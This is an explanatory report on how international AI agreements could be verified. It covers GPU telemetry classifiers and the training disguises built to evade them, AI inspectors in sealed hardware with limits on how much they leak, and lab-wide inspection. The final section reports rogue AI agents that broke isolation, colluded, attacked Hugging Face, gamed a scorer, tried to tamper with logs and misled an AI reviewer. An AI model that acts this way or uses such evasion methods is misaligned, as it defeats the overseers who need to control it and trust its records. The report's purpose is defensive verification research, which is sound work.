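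The classifier relies heavily on how the readings change over time. Training repeats nearly the same step thousands of times, which gives the power trace a regular rhythm. A chip that serves customers is busy when requests arrive and may sit idle between them. Training a large model also requires many chips to exchange results at every step, and this traffic shows up in each chip's readings.

### What the readings give away

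The nine readings contain no model weights, training data or user text. A developer would reveal far less by sharing them than by sharing its code. But a rival could get some idea of a model's size from its memory use, and could tell from several months of readings when a laboratory's large training runs began, stalled and finished.

More detailed physical measurements can reveal much more. Rahman and Tajdari cite an experiment in which researchers worked out the structure of a neural network from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable. *Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites work that used heat and power readings, along with assumptions about a model's design, to extract information about its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Because verification by hardware signals protects privacy only when the readings are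 crude, an agreement would have to limit how often and how precisely the verifying party may measure.

### From readings to a verdict

To build a classifier, researchers first record hardware signals from known work. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine kinds of Nvidia chip, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data centre chip. In 867 runs the chips trained a model, and in 421 of those the researchers tried to disguise the training. Another 352 runs used a finished model, for example to answer questions or transcribe speech. The remaining 185 included scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle chips.

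Next, software cuts each trace into short windows and describes each one with a fixed set of numbers, called features. A 30-second window holds 270 readings, from which the software calculates 166 features. Most are ordinary statistics, such as the average power or the highest temperature. Others measure repeating patterns. Suppose a chip draws 600 watts for four seconds and 300 watts for the fifth, over and over. If the software shifts a copy of the trace by five seconds, the copy matches the original, which shows that the pattern repeats every five seconds.

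The classifier learns which combinations of features go with training. Rahman and Tajdari's best version was a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a window, such as whether the power varied by more than a certain amount, and the forest combines the trees' results into a probability that the chip was training. The forest was 98.2 percent accurate, compared with 89.8 percent for a weighted sum of the features, so combinations of features clearly help identify training.

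Someone then has to decide how high the classifier's probability must be to raise an alarm. A regulator looking for secret training might investigate anything above 20 percent and accept many false alarms. A cloud company that doesn't want to accuse its customers might wait for 90 percent. Either can change the threshold without retraining the classifier.

The last step is to test the classifier on traces it did not learn from. Rahman and Tajdari never split windows from the same run between the training and test sets. They also held out entire kinds of chip, workload and disguise for testing, which is closer to what a verifying party would face.

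### How accurate it was

Across the whole collection, the classifier labeled 98.2 percent of windows correctly, with a detection rate of 98.9 percent and a false alarm rate of 3.1 percent. Shortening the windows to five seconds made almost no difference. These figures somewhat overstate the classifier's performance because the researchers ran most workloads several times, so it had usually learned from other runs of the same program. When they held ordinary workloads out of training completely, accuracy was still 97.6 percent.

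The classifier also worked well on unfamiliar hardware. When it was trained on eight kinds of chip and tested on undisguised workloads on a ninth, it was right more than 99 percent of the time, whichever chip was left out. Training on a variety of chips was essential, since versions trained on a single consumer chip often scored below 50 percent on data centre chips.

A false alarm rate of 3.1 percent would be a serious problem in a real data centre. A chip that serves customers all day produces 2,880 separate 30-second windows, and the classifier would wrongly flag about 88 of them. With 10,000 chips, that is roughly 880,000 false alarms a day. The verifying party could ignore isolated alarms and act only if the classifier flagged the same chips for hours. This would remove random errors, but a legitimate program that resembles training could set off the alarm all day.

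This experiment doesn't show how common such programs are. Rahman and Tajdari list several types of work they did not test, including serving many users at once, as AI companies do. They also used at most eight chips in a single machine, trained no model larger than 70 billion parameters, and tested only Nvidia chips released since 2020. Google trains models on chips it designs itself, and an agreement with China would have to cover Huawei's chips.

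### Five rounds of disguise

In each round, Rahman and Tajdari devised new ways to disguise training, measured how many got past the existing classifier, and then retrained it. They produced 20 families of disguises. In the fifth round, they gave the attacker access to the classifier's inner workings. The table shows the range of detection rates across the disguises in each round.

| Round | Before retraining | After retraining, on a disguise left out of the training |
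|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | 71–100% | 100% |
| 5, attacker has studied the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The classifier always detected a disguise after training on examples of it. For families of disguises it had not seen, its detection rate averaged 92.2 percent, but it was 42.6 percent for the hardest family and below 90 percent for four others. The worst result matters more than the average because a cheater would choose the disguise most likely to work.

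Rahman and Tajdari call the fifth round a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer stealing the classifier from a regulator. Between rival states, however, it could be normal, because the inspected state would want to examine the classifier before letting it run and could then practise evading it. The verifying state could keep its classifier secret by running it on its own territory, but the hardware readings would then have to leave the inspected site.

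The results for several chips are more encouraging. Even when the disguise was new to it, the classifier detected at least 99.6 percent of attempts to hide training spread over several chips in one machine. Since a frontier model needs thousands of chips, Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the defender has the advantage in the cases that matter most. They also expect disguises to slow training so much that hiding a frontier run would not be worthwhile. Both conclusions are plausible, but they extrapolate from eight chips to thousands, and the researchers leave measuring the slowdown for an informed attacker to future work. The same two people also developed both the disguises and the classifier, using standard AI software, whereas a state could assign hundreds of engineers to disguising its training.

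### Recognising language-model training from power alone

*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, takes a narrower approach. It examines whether high-frequency power readings from one GPU, the kind of chip most AI developers use, are enough to recognise the training of a large language model (LLM). The classifier is one-class, meaning it learns only from examples of such training. It then measures how far each new power trace is from those examples.

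The study's examples were training runs of Llama, a family of language models from Meta. Training runs of Qwen, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba, were close to these examples, even though the classifier had not been trained on any Qwen runs. Runs in which a finished model produced text were further away, as was the training of ResNet-50, which recognises images. The training of BERT, an older language model that learns by filling in missing words instead of predicting the next one, was difficult to classify because it fell near the boundary.

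A one-class classifier can be built from examples of training alone, which is useful because nobody could collect examples of everything else a data centre might do. But it is better at confirming a declaration than at detecting hidden training. If a company says that certain chips trained a language model last week, a close match to the examples supports the claim. A poor match shows only that the work didn't resemble the examples, and it could still have been another kind of training. To look for hidden training, the verifying party might do better to build the classifier from examples of the declared work of serving customers, then investigate anything that doesn't match.

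### Whether the readings are genuine

All of these results assume that the readings are true. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) identifies this as the main weakness of the chips' own readings, because the operator controls the software that collects them. An operator that wanted to hide a training run could report invented numbers.

A cloud company monitoring its customers has less reason to worry about tampering than a government checking the owner of a data centre, because the company reads the chips itself and its customers control only the programs they run. Rahman and Tajdari say the government would need three protections: a way to read the chip that the owner cannot alter, a digital signature on the readings, and proof that the monitoring software is the agreed version. The first two would have to be built into the hardware, so the classifier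 depends on the same secure chips that Baker and colleagues doubt would withstand a determined state today.

The verifying party could instead attach its own instrument, such as the current probe that *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels* considers for the power supply of a single chip. The operator would keep full control of the chip. Rahman and Tajdari tried a cheap version by plugging one of their computers into a household smart plug. During ordinary work, the plug's measurements closely followed the chip's own power readings. The plug also measured power use that the chip's readings did not include. Under several disguises, the rest of the computer drew 180 to 230 watts instead of the usual 68 to 80.

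*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) deals with the harder case in which neither the computer nor the chip can be trusted. It uses the chip's timing and memory behaviour as evidence of how heavily the chip is working. This could help show that a supposedly idle chip is busy, but would not by itself show that the chip is being used for training.

Measurement error also limits this method. Nvidia says the power readings on two old generations of its chips are accurate to within plus or minus 5 percent, and *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that the company gives no accuracy figure for the total-energy counter on the processor used in its A100 chip. If a verifier compared the total energy used by 10,000 chips with the declared work, and all the readings were 5 percent too low, the error could hide the consumption of about 500 chips.

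### Using a language model to read the trace

A general-purpose language model could serve as the classifier. It would receive the readings as text and return a verdict, a confidence level and the signals behind the verdict, such as power rising and falling every five seconds while memory use stayed constant. A human investigator could check that explanation against the readings. A random forest can be used to rank features by importance, but few people would find a list of weighted statistics persuasive.

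The forest looks better on the other counts. It learned from more than a thousand labelled runs, and the relevant combinations of features are hard to spot in a column of numbers, so a language model without similar training would probably be less accurate. The reasons a language model gives for its answers may also not be the real ones. It would also need much more computation. Ten thousand chips produce 28.8 million 30-second windows a day, so at roughly 1,000 tokens per window, a language model would have to process almost 29 billion tokens a day. A forest needs only a few thousand simple comparisons for each window.

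The forest's results are also easy to reproduce, because the same readings always give the same probability. A language model's answer can change with the wording of its instructions or with rounding differences between machines. Two states could standardize the instructions and settings, but they would still have to show that the answers the model labels "90 percent confident" are right nine times in ten.

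The forest could scan every trace, and the language model could read only the few that the forest flags. The language model would then be useful mainly for comparing those traces with other evidence, such as job labels and maintenance records, which a forest trained on hardware readings cannot interpret.

### Reinforcement learning blurs the line

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make successful behaviour more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and only the adjustment involves a backward pass. A developer can do both on the same chips in turn or use a separate group of chips for each.

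Suppose a laboratory uses 10,000 chips for reinforcement learning, with 8,000 producing attempts and 2,000 adjusting the model. A perfect classifier would report that 80 percent of the chips were running a model, but all 10,000 are helping to make the model more capable. If an agreement limited training and counted only the chips flagged as training, it would miss four-fifths of the chips involved. If the same chips alternated between the two jobs, the result would depend on which part of the cycle the measurement window covered.

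Rahman and Tajdari do not name reinforcement learning among their workloads, so their accuracy figures may not apply to it. Negotiators could specify that generating a model's attempts at tasks for use in training counts as training. The verifying party would then need other evidence to identify the chips doing this. Network traffic might help, because these chips regularly receive updated copies of the model, while a model that serves customers changes much less often. The destination of the outputs might also help, since answers to customers leave the data centre and training attempts go to a grader.

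### What an alarm can justify

The best use of a workload classifier is to decide where to look more closely. Suppose a company declares that 2,000 chips spent a night serving customers, and the classifier flags 400 of them for six hours. The verifying party can ask the company to open its commitments for those chips and hours. If one in ten of those records breaks the rule, an inspector who recognizes every violation needs about 30 random samples for a 95 percent chance of finding one, compared with about 3,000 if one record in 1,000 breaks it.

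An alarm by itself is weak evidence of a violation, because permitted and forbidden training can produce the same readings. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, another LessWrong post, argues that even the overall split between training and inference is too coarse to verify restraint in AI development. The split is especially inadequate for checking the rule that a human must approve every AI-designed experiment. An AI agent designs an experiment by inference, and the experiment itself may be a short training run like thousands of permitted ones.

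The absence of alarms proves even less, because the classifier covers only the chips it is attached to and can't detect training at undeclared sites. A developer might also divide a large run among several cloud companies, each of which would see only a modest job. Rahman and Tajdari cite an argument that regulators could detect this, but every company would have to classify its own workloads reliably and someone would have to combine the results. The classifier is also weakest on single chips, and useful research experiments can be that small. All five families that it detected less than 90 percent of the time were single-chip cases.

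## Letting an AI system read secret records and return only a short answer

A hardware alarm or a random sample gives the verifier a list of records to check, but the inspected party will still refuse to show them to a rival. People have long dealt with this by finding a third party both sides trust, who reads everything and reports only the conclusion. Rival states rarely agree on such a person. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) proposed that a capable AI model could do the job instead.

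A simple example is a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their fortunes. They agree on a model, its instructions, the allowed input (two whole numbers) and the allowed output (the word "first" or "second"). Each enters a number, and both see the one-word answer. This arrangement is an information barrier with a language model in place of the radiation detector. It could also serve a regulator who wants to know whether a company handles its customers' data safely. The model would read the company's code and database, and could answer only "YES" or "NO".

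Shumailov and colleagues set three conditions for trusting a model in this role:

- **It keeps no memory.** The model must not learn from or store what it reads, so that nothing from one inspection can surface in a later one.
- **Information flow is restricted.** Both parties must be able to fix what goes in, which model and instructions process it and what comes out, and to check that these are really in use.
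- **The model is trustworthy and able enough.** It must be capable of the task, and both parties must expect it to do the task as they intend.

They think developers can meet each condition only partly today. The first two are engineering problems. In an extreme solution, a manufacturer would build the model permanently into a chip, and the parties would X-ray the chip to compare it with its blueprints. The parties would then keep the chip in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and cut its power to erase its memory. None of this would show that the model has sound judgement, is free of bias, or resists text planted to mislead it.

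In a small test, Shumailov and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, 1,000 random networks of 5 to 25 points, each with a proposed colouring, and asked whether any two connected points had the same colour. The model was right 35 percent of the time and recognised only 14 percent of the valid colourings. Newer models would probably do better, but a few lines of ordinary code can do this check perfectly, and the model wrote correct checking code more often than it checked a colouring correctly itself. An AI inspector should use ordinary programs for anything that has an exact answer and use its own judgement only for questions of meaning.

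### How this compares with cryptography

Cryptographers mainly answer questions about secret data with zero-knowledge proofs or with secure multi-party computation, in which the parties exchange scrambled messages and jointly calculate a result without seeing each other's data. Breaking either method would typically require solving a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve. An AI model offers no such assurance. Shumailov and colleagues think this weakness is partly unavoidable, because human language is too imprecise for anyone to prove that a model interpreted a question correctly.

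Cryptography is much slower than a trusted execution environment. In *TRUCE*, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) ran the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 on the same test items in three ways. Each item took 0.053 seconds on an ordinary machine, 0.054 seconds in a trusted execution environment and 12.3 seconds with multi-party computation, a cryptographic method. For all 5,153 items, the machines exchanged 199 terabytes of data with multi-party computation, compared with 26 gigabytes with the trusted execution environment. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) cite other cryptographic systems that need five to eight minutes to produce one token with a model of this size. At five minutes per token, an AI inspector that wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before answering would take about three and a half days.

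| | Cryptographic methods | AI model in a sealed machine |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it suits | Exact ones, such as whether a training run stayed below a limit | Open ones, such as whether an experiment was meant to improve an AI system |
| What both sides must trust | Mathematics, and sometimes that the parties follow the protocol | The hardware, the software around the model and the model's judgement |
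| Time per item in *TRUCE* | 12.3 seconds | 0.054 seconds |
| Likely failure | Too slow, or nobody can write the question as a formula | A wrong answer that looks like a right one |

Cryptographic proofs and AI inspectors can work together. For example, a proof could establish how much computing a job used, while an AI inspector judged what the job was for.

### Agentic Witnessing, step by step

Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, turned the idea into a working prototype. Antony Rowstron works at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder. His system has three software agents. One asks questions for the verifying party, another looks after the inspected party's files, and the third, which he calls the auditor, is the AI inspector. An audit goes as follows:

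1. The inspected party signs a ticket that limits the audit, for example to 40 questions and 50 requests for files or searches per question.
2. The inspector starts up inside a trusted execution environment. The processor signs a statement of which program it has loaded, and both parties compare this with the program's published source code.
3. The inspected party computes a fingerprint of every file and gives the inspector the full list. If a file changes during the audit, its fingerprint will no longer match and the inspector stops.
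4. The verifying party's agent, which also uses a language model, breaks a broad requirement into narrow questions. It sends them one at a time and chooses each in light of the earlier answers.
5. The inspector explores the files with three tools, which list files, open a file and search the collection.
6. It answers "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A simple filter outside the model blocks anything else.
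7. The inspector and the inspected party record every request and response in a shared transcript, and both sign it.
8. The verifying party receives a signed certificate for each answer. The inspector also writes out its reasons, but encrypts them so that only the inspected party can read them.

The transcript is a chain of fingerprints. If h is the formula that computes a fingerprint, the chain begins with H₀ = h(file list, ticket), and each exchange adds a link:

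**Hᵢ = h(Hᵢ₋₁, requestᵢ, responseᵢ)**

Each link depends on the one before it, so nobody can remove or alter an exchange without changing all the later fingerprints. The transcript would also preserve evidence of any misleading text that the inspected party planted in a file. Rowstron used two formal verification tools to check the protocol's messages, but not the inspector's judgement. In the simplified model that the tools analysed, an attacker could not obtain the files and the inspected party could not disown the transcript.

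The arrangement favours the inspected party in some respects. The verifying party cannot see the reasons for an answer unless the inspected party decrypts them. The inspected party learns every question and sees which files the inspector opens, which may reveal what the verifying party suspects. The inspected party also runs the search tool and could leave an incriminating file out of the results. The inspector would notice only if it later opened that file for some other reason. Running the search tool inside the sealed machine would be safer.

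### The test on 21 codebases

Rowstron tested the system on the code behind 21 published computer science papers, treating the code as if it were secret. The verifying party's agent had the paper and five broad questions:

1. Does the code implement what the paper describes?
2. Is there good evidence that the paper's results came from this code?
3. Is the code complete, and has anyone tested it?
4. Is it of production or prototype quality?
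5. Are its cryptographic parts correct?

The expected verdict on the first two questions was "yes" for every paper, and the system gave it in 37 of 42 cases. Rowstron read the other five verdicts and thought they were correct. One repository mentioned the paper's system by name but lacked its main components. Another lacked the scripts for the paper's experiments, apparently because they were in a different branch. An honest AI laboratory could fail an audit in the same way if it handed over an incomplete set of records.

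As a negative control, Rowstron repeated the audits with a randomly chosen wrong paper for each codebase. The system answered "no" to the first two questions every time. This test was easy because the wrong papers described different systems, whereas a cheating laboratory would make its records look almost right. An early draft of Rowstron's own paper provided a better test, because it described a limit on the number of questions before he had programmed that limit. The system detected that the limit was missing, but this is only one example.

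The last three questions do not depend on the paper, so their verdicts should have stayed the same in the control run, but 18 of the 63 (29 percent) changed. Rowstron thinks these were borderline cases. In four of them, the verdict on whether the cryptography was correct went from "no" to "yes", although the code was identical. An inspected party that disliked its first result would have good reason to ask for a second audit.

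Rowstron did not establish the true answer to every question, so there is no overall accuracy figure. Instead, he gave Gemini CLI, a Google coding tool, full access to the code and asked it the same questions. Its answers differed from the system's on 11 of 105 verdicts, none of them on the first two questions. This is a weak check because the tool appears to have used the same underlying model, and it had access to the system's verdicts.

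Some of the disagreements are still informative. In one repository, Gemini CLI found that the source files were empty shells. The system had correctly concluded that this code did not implement the paper, but when asked another question, it said the code seemed complete. It kept no memory between broad questions, so it did not notice the contradiction. The inspector's memory can be erased after an audit to protect the inspected party, but erasing it during the audit makes the answers worse.

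The audits took 20 to 85 minutes each, and the system spent at least 96 percent of that time waiting for the language model. Each audit used 23 to 54 narrow questions. Seven of the 21 audits used more than 40, so they would have run out of questions if Rowstron's suggested limit had applied to the whole audit.

Rowstron describes two ways to run the inspector. A small open model, such as an 8-billion-parameter Llama, could run entirely inside the sealed machine. Or the inspector could send what it reads to a frontier model on another company's servers, which should give better answers but means trusting that company with the data. He tested only the second way, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so the results don't show how much worse a small model would be. His computer lacked the necessary security hardware, so he simulated the sealed environment.

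A business with a confidentiality contract might accept the remote version, but a Chinese laboratory would be very unlikely to send its training code to Google. The experiment is therefore evidence that a strong model can answer questions about a codebase in very short replies, but not that it can do so while keeping the code secret from everyone else.

### How much forty answers can reveal

A hostile verifying party could use the inspector to steal secrets by asking, for example, whether the first digit of a secret key is 1, then asking about the second digit, and so on. Rowstron limits this by counting the possible answers. Each reply is one of four words, so 40 replies can form at most 4⁴⁰ different sequences. This equals 2⁸⁰, so the verifying party can learn at most 80 bits, however cleverly it phrases its questions. In general, K questions with A possible answers release at most:

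**K × log₂(A) bits**

With four answers, log₂(4) is 2, and 40 × 2 = 80.

A typical encryption key has 256 bits. One session could release up to 80 of them, leaving at least 176 unknown, which is far too many to guess. Four sessions could release the whole key. Three might be enough in practice, because they could release 240 bits and a computer could quickly try all 65,536 possibilities for the remaining 16. This is the worst case, in which the attacker makes the inspector use all four possible answers to each question as a code. With true-or-false questions, each answer gives one bit, so stealing the whole key takes seven sessions.

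The query budget therefore has to cover all sessions about the same data and all parties that might share their answers, because four allied governments with one session each could learn as much as one government with four. The inspector cannot keep count because it retains nothing after a session ends. The inspected party can, since it signs a ticket for each session, but it might avoid difficult questions by falsely claiming that the budget has run out, so the agreement should set the size of the budget.

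The bound limits how much information leaks, but not how valuable it is. Copying a one-terabyte model at 80 bits per session would take 100 billion sessions, but a single answer of "true" could reveal that a rival laboratory uses a particular training method, which might save months of experiments. So the parties also need to control what the questions are about. Rowstron suggests letting the inspected party approve each question before the inspector answers it, while Shumailov and colleagues would have both sides agree on fixed instructions in advance. Either way, the inspected party gets a veto and some warning of what the other side wants to know.

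The time the inspector takes to reply can also carry information, which the 80-bit limit does not include. When Rowstron put simple questions to the system about its own code, the replies took between 16 and 126 seconds. If a verifying party could reliably distinguish 16 different delays, each reply could carry another 4 bits, and the limit for 40 questions would rise from 80 to 240 bits. Rowstron proposes making every reply take the same time, for example 20 minutes, but has not built this. Forty questions would then take more than 13 hours, which is tolerable for a monthly inspection.

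### Allowing longer answers

Duddu and He, of the Vector Institute and the University of Waterloo in Canada, let the model reply in ordinary sentences and try to stop it from revealing secrets. They ran open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on real sealed hardware, an Intel processor with an Nvidia H100 chip. They built three applications:

- One party holds a private document, and others ask questions about it.
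- Several parties hold private lists and learn only which categories the lists have in common. Two banks could discover that both have flagged shell companies, for example, without naming any accounts.
- One party holds a private database, and others search it without the machine's owner learning which records were relevant.

Sealing the machine did not stop the model from revealing secrets in its answers. Duddu and He asked unprotected models questions designed to extract sensitive details, and the models revealed them in 49 to 100 percent of cases. The researchers added several defences. They trained each model against an artificial opponent that altered the model's internal numbers to make it leak. A second model checked every answer and rewrote any that seemed to reveal a secret. The researchers also padded the answers to a fixed length so that the time taken would not depend on the content.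 For the database, the model read every record in the same order for every search.

The table shows the results for questions about a private document. The leak rates include paraphrased secrets. The answer scores measure how closely the replies matched the correct answers, with 1 as a perfect match.

| Model | Leak rate, no defences | After training | After training and checking | Answer score, before and after |
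|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 100% | 20% | 3% | 0.64, 0.62 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 12% | 1% | 0.81, 0.80 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59% | 21% | 2% | 0.73, 0.71 |

In all three applications, the full set of defences reduced leakage to 5 percent or less. Most answer scores fell only slightly, although Gemma's score for finding shared categories dropped from 0.78 to 0.64. The models also scored 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points lower on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

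The defences made the system slower. A model took 2 to 3 seconds to answer a question about a document, the check added 8.6 seconds, and rewriting an answer added another 29.4. Producing signed evidence of what the machine had done added less than 0.2 percent. Searching the database took the most time, because the search time grows with the number of records. Duddu and He consider the method impractical beyond about 100,000 records, and a large AI laboratory could easily have more.

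A 5 percent leak rate is too high between rival states. If each of 40 hostile questions had an independent 5 percent chance of extracting a secret, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87 percent. Restricting the system to Rowstron's four fixed answers protects secrets much better. Longer answers are better suited to an evaluator under contract with a company, where the evaluator needs explanations and a small leak would do limited harm.

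The true leak rate is probably higher than the measured one. Duddu and He counted only secrets that an automated tool had identified in advance by looking for names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers. A laboratory's most valuable secret is more likely to be a training method, which such a tool would miss. Duddu and He also used the same model, Qwen3-8B, to remove paraphrased secrets and to judge whether any remained, so it may have missed the same leaks both times.

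### A treaty question worked through

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists reviews of AI training code among 28 possible ways to verify limits on research, but warns that some are not ready to use. An AI inspector could do such a review without showing the code to a rival. Suppose a laboratory's repository for November contains 1,200 training jobs, each with its code, job record, AI agent logs and any record of approval. The verifying state wants to know whether a human approved every job.

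The two states first have to define their terms. They might agree that a training job is any job that changes a model's weights, and that an approval is a named researcher's signature given before the job started. They also choose the inspector and set the maximum number of queries.

Rowstron's protocol protects the files only once the audit starts, so the inspector first compares the file list with the commitments the laboratory handed over in November. If a record is missing, the audit stops.

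The verifying state then asks whether the repository contains a training job without a valid approval. The inspector is limited to 50 requests per question, so it could open only a small fraction of the 1,200 job records. It therefore needs an ordinary program inside the sealed machine to compare every signature with its job's start time. Rowstron suggests letting the inspector run code as an extension to his system.

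Suppose the program clears 1,185 jobs and the inspector reads the records of the other 15. It finds that 12 only tested existing models, so the rule did not apply. Two had valid approvals filed under the wrong job number. The last was a training job that an AI agent started at night. The inspector finds no approval for that job, so it answers "true".

The verifying state can find out which job this was by asking whether it is among the first 600, then repeatedly halving the remaining list. Eleven such questions are enough, because 2¹¹ (2,048) is more than the number of jobs. Including the first question, the state has used 12 of its 40 questions and learned at most 24 bits.

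The verifying state can use the remaining 28 questions to ask what the records mean, such as whether the agent designed the experiment itself, or whether the researchers who signed other approvals had examined the code. Questions about the quality of a review resemble the vaguer ones in Rowstron's test, where 29 percent of the verdicts changed between runs. The verifying state should treat those answers as leads to follow up.

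Letting the program clear most of the jobs also makes false alarms less likely. Suppose all 1,200 jobs were compliant, but the inspector had a 1 percent chance of wrongly flagging each job it judged. If it judged every job itself, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or almost 100 percent, so the answer would almost certainly be "true" whether or not the laboratory had cheated. If it judged only 15 jobs, the chance would be 14 percent. That is still high for an accusation between states, so the laboratory needs an opportunity to respond. It can decrypt the inspector's reasons, see which job was flagged, and look for an approval that the inspector missed.

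### Who makes the sealed chip

All of these designs depend on the sealed machine being secure. Some organisations already accept that dependence. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot that tested a secret Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on secret safety questions from MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces AI benchmarks. The test ran on a sealed Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud, so neither side had to show the other its material. The AI in this pilot was being tested rather than inspecting records, but an AI inspector would need the same kind of machine.

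Trask and colleagues also explain why the chip maker has to be trustworthy. The maker burns secret numbers into each processor, which uses them to create a signing key, and publishes a certificate showing that the key is genuine. When the processor signs a fingerprint of its software, outsiders can check the signature against the certificate. They can also rebuild the software from its public source code and confirm that the fingerprint matches. But they cannot rebuild the processor's lowest layer of software, which Intel and AMD keep secret. If the secret numbers leaked, or the maker misused the keys behind its certificates, an ordinary computer that copied everything it was given could pass for a sealed one.

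A business's usual fear is that the cloud company will look at its data. Trask and colleagues point out that the cloud company would need the chip maker's help to do so, which many customers will consider unlikely. In the pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so keeping MLCommons' questions secret ultimately depended on the chip makers.

Rival states have more reason to worry, because Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American companies and China could not rule out that the US government had secretly obtained their keys. The United States would have the same concern about a Chinese chip. An inspected state that kept the machine in its own building could also attack it physically, for example by measuring its power use. Duddu and He leave such attacks out of their analysis. Shumailov and colleagues add that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips do not protect data in their own memory as sealed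 central processors do, so operators have to isolate them and switch them off between uses.

The states could try to build a chip they both trust, but this would be difficult. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of ways to verify a chip's design and manufacture, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Scher and Thiergart found little precedent for a fast processor that both sides trust, and list shared computing facilities among the measures that need substantial work well in advance. Baker and colleagues say that more research is needed on small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure.

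Cankaya's separate working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes comparing the results of redundant machines, each trusted by a different party, instead of relying on a shared chip. Keeping the records secret would then depend on physically isolating those machines and checking everything that leaves them, rather than on a manufacturer's key.

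## Reading a developer's internal logs, code and messages

An inspector that can answer only "true" or "false" protects a laboratory's secrets, but the verifying party can't read the passage behind an answer, ask a researcher what a phrase meant, or notice a problem that nobody thought to ask about. The more open approach is to let outsiders into the company, show them its records and give them AI systems to search those records. This exposes much more of the company's confidential information. So far only companies have accepted it, with evaluators they chose themselves.

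### Whole-Lab Inspection

The most ambitious version is meant for rival states. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, an August 2026 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes that the United States and China each send inspectors into the other's leading AI companies. Under this scheme, called Whole-Lab Inspection, the inspectors could walk through offices and data centres, question staff, and have read-only access to staff messages, work logs, code and computing records.

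No team of people could read all of a developer's logs, code and messages, so the inspectors would direct AI agents to look for possible violations. The agents could be the company's own or outside ones that the inspectors trust. To check the rule that a human must approve every AI-designed experiment, for example, an agent might compare job records with the messages sent around the same time. It could report a job that another agent submitted at night and that no researcher mentioned until the results came in. A human inspector would read the original records and ask the team about the job.

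AI Frontiers suggests starting with the jobs that use the most computing power and checking whether they are research into stronger models. This is a sensible use of time, but an experiment on a few chips would be thousands of places down the list. Searching the messages could help find such experiments, because researchers tend to discuss an important result even if it came from a small job.

The commentary argues that none of this needs new technology. Most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, and save logs of experiments and computing jobs. Inspectors would only need permission to read these recordings and logs. To look for hidden projects, they could compare chip makers' production and sales records with the chips AI companies declare, then check satellite images and electricity use.

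This is an advantage over designs such as Cankaya's, which depend on unfinished equipment. But the company still runs the logging system and could leave a secret team out of the logs. The proposal relies on inspectors in the building to notice that people or chips are unaccounted for, and this would become harder as AI agents replaced the people.

Each country would be giving its companies' trade secrets to its main rival, but AI Frontiers argues that the rival can get most of them anyway. Employees change jobs, publish research and post breakthroughs on the company's internal messaging system. A state can also bribe or coerce insiders, break into networks or plant spyware in hardware. If one country raced ahead, the other would soon steal its methods and catch up.

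The reply shows that the secrets are poorly protected, but it doesn't show that opening the files would do companies little harm. A thief risks exposure and gets only fragments, often late, whereas an inspector with a search tool could find any of the company's methods on the day someone wrote it down. Companies are also trying to improve their security, and the more they succeed, the more secrecy they would lose by admitting inspectors.

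The commentary's main precedent is nuclear arms control, in which Russian and American inspectors visited each other's bases and counted warheads by hand. But the count didn't require either side to reveal how its warheads worked. When inspectors needed to confirm what was inside a container, engineers had to develop information barriers to protect the design. Whole-Lab Inspection is closer to letting inspectors read the blueprints. Two governments might still agree to it if they feared each other's progress more than the loss of their own secrets. Within one country, the objection to such inspections is mainly commercial, and a government could overrule it.

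### How AI read the records of the Hugging Face attack

The investigation of OpenAI's runaway agents in August 2026 is the best-documented case of outsiders using AI to search a developer's internal records. OpenAI had been testing the agents on hacking problems, some of which were impossible. According to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*, about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation found a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the findings that the agents found a way to cheat on every problem within four hours, then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept their cheats, and that they tried to tamper with logs.

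*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt learned in six days at OpenAI. If all three had read for eight hours a day, they would have had about seven seconds for each message or file, and no time for the agents' much longer records of their own reasoning. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the hacks, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

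Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said the main problem was that the AI analysis was "very credulous". The rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it, according to *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express. This weakness matters for any AI inspector that reads agent logs, because the logs are full of the agents' own explanations. If an agent writes that it is "checking a configuration" and then copies a password, a credulous inspector will report a configuration check. One remedy would be to have the inspector list what the agent did, using only its commands and their results, before it reads the agent's explanations.

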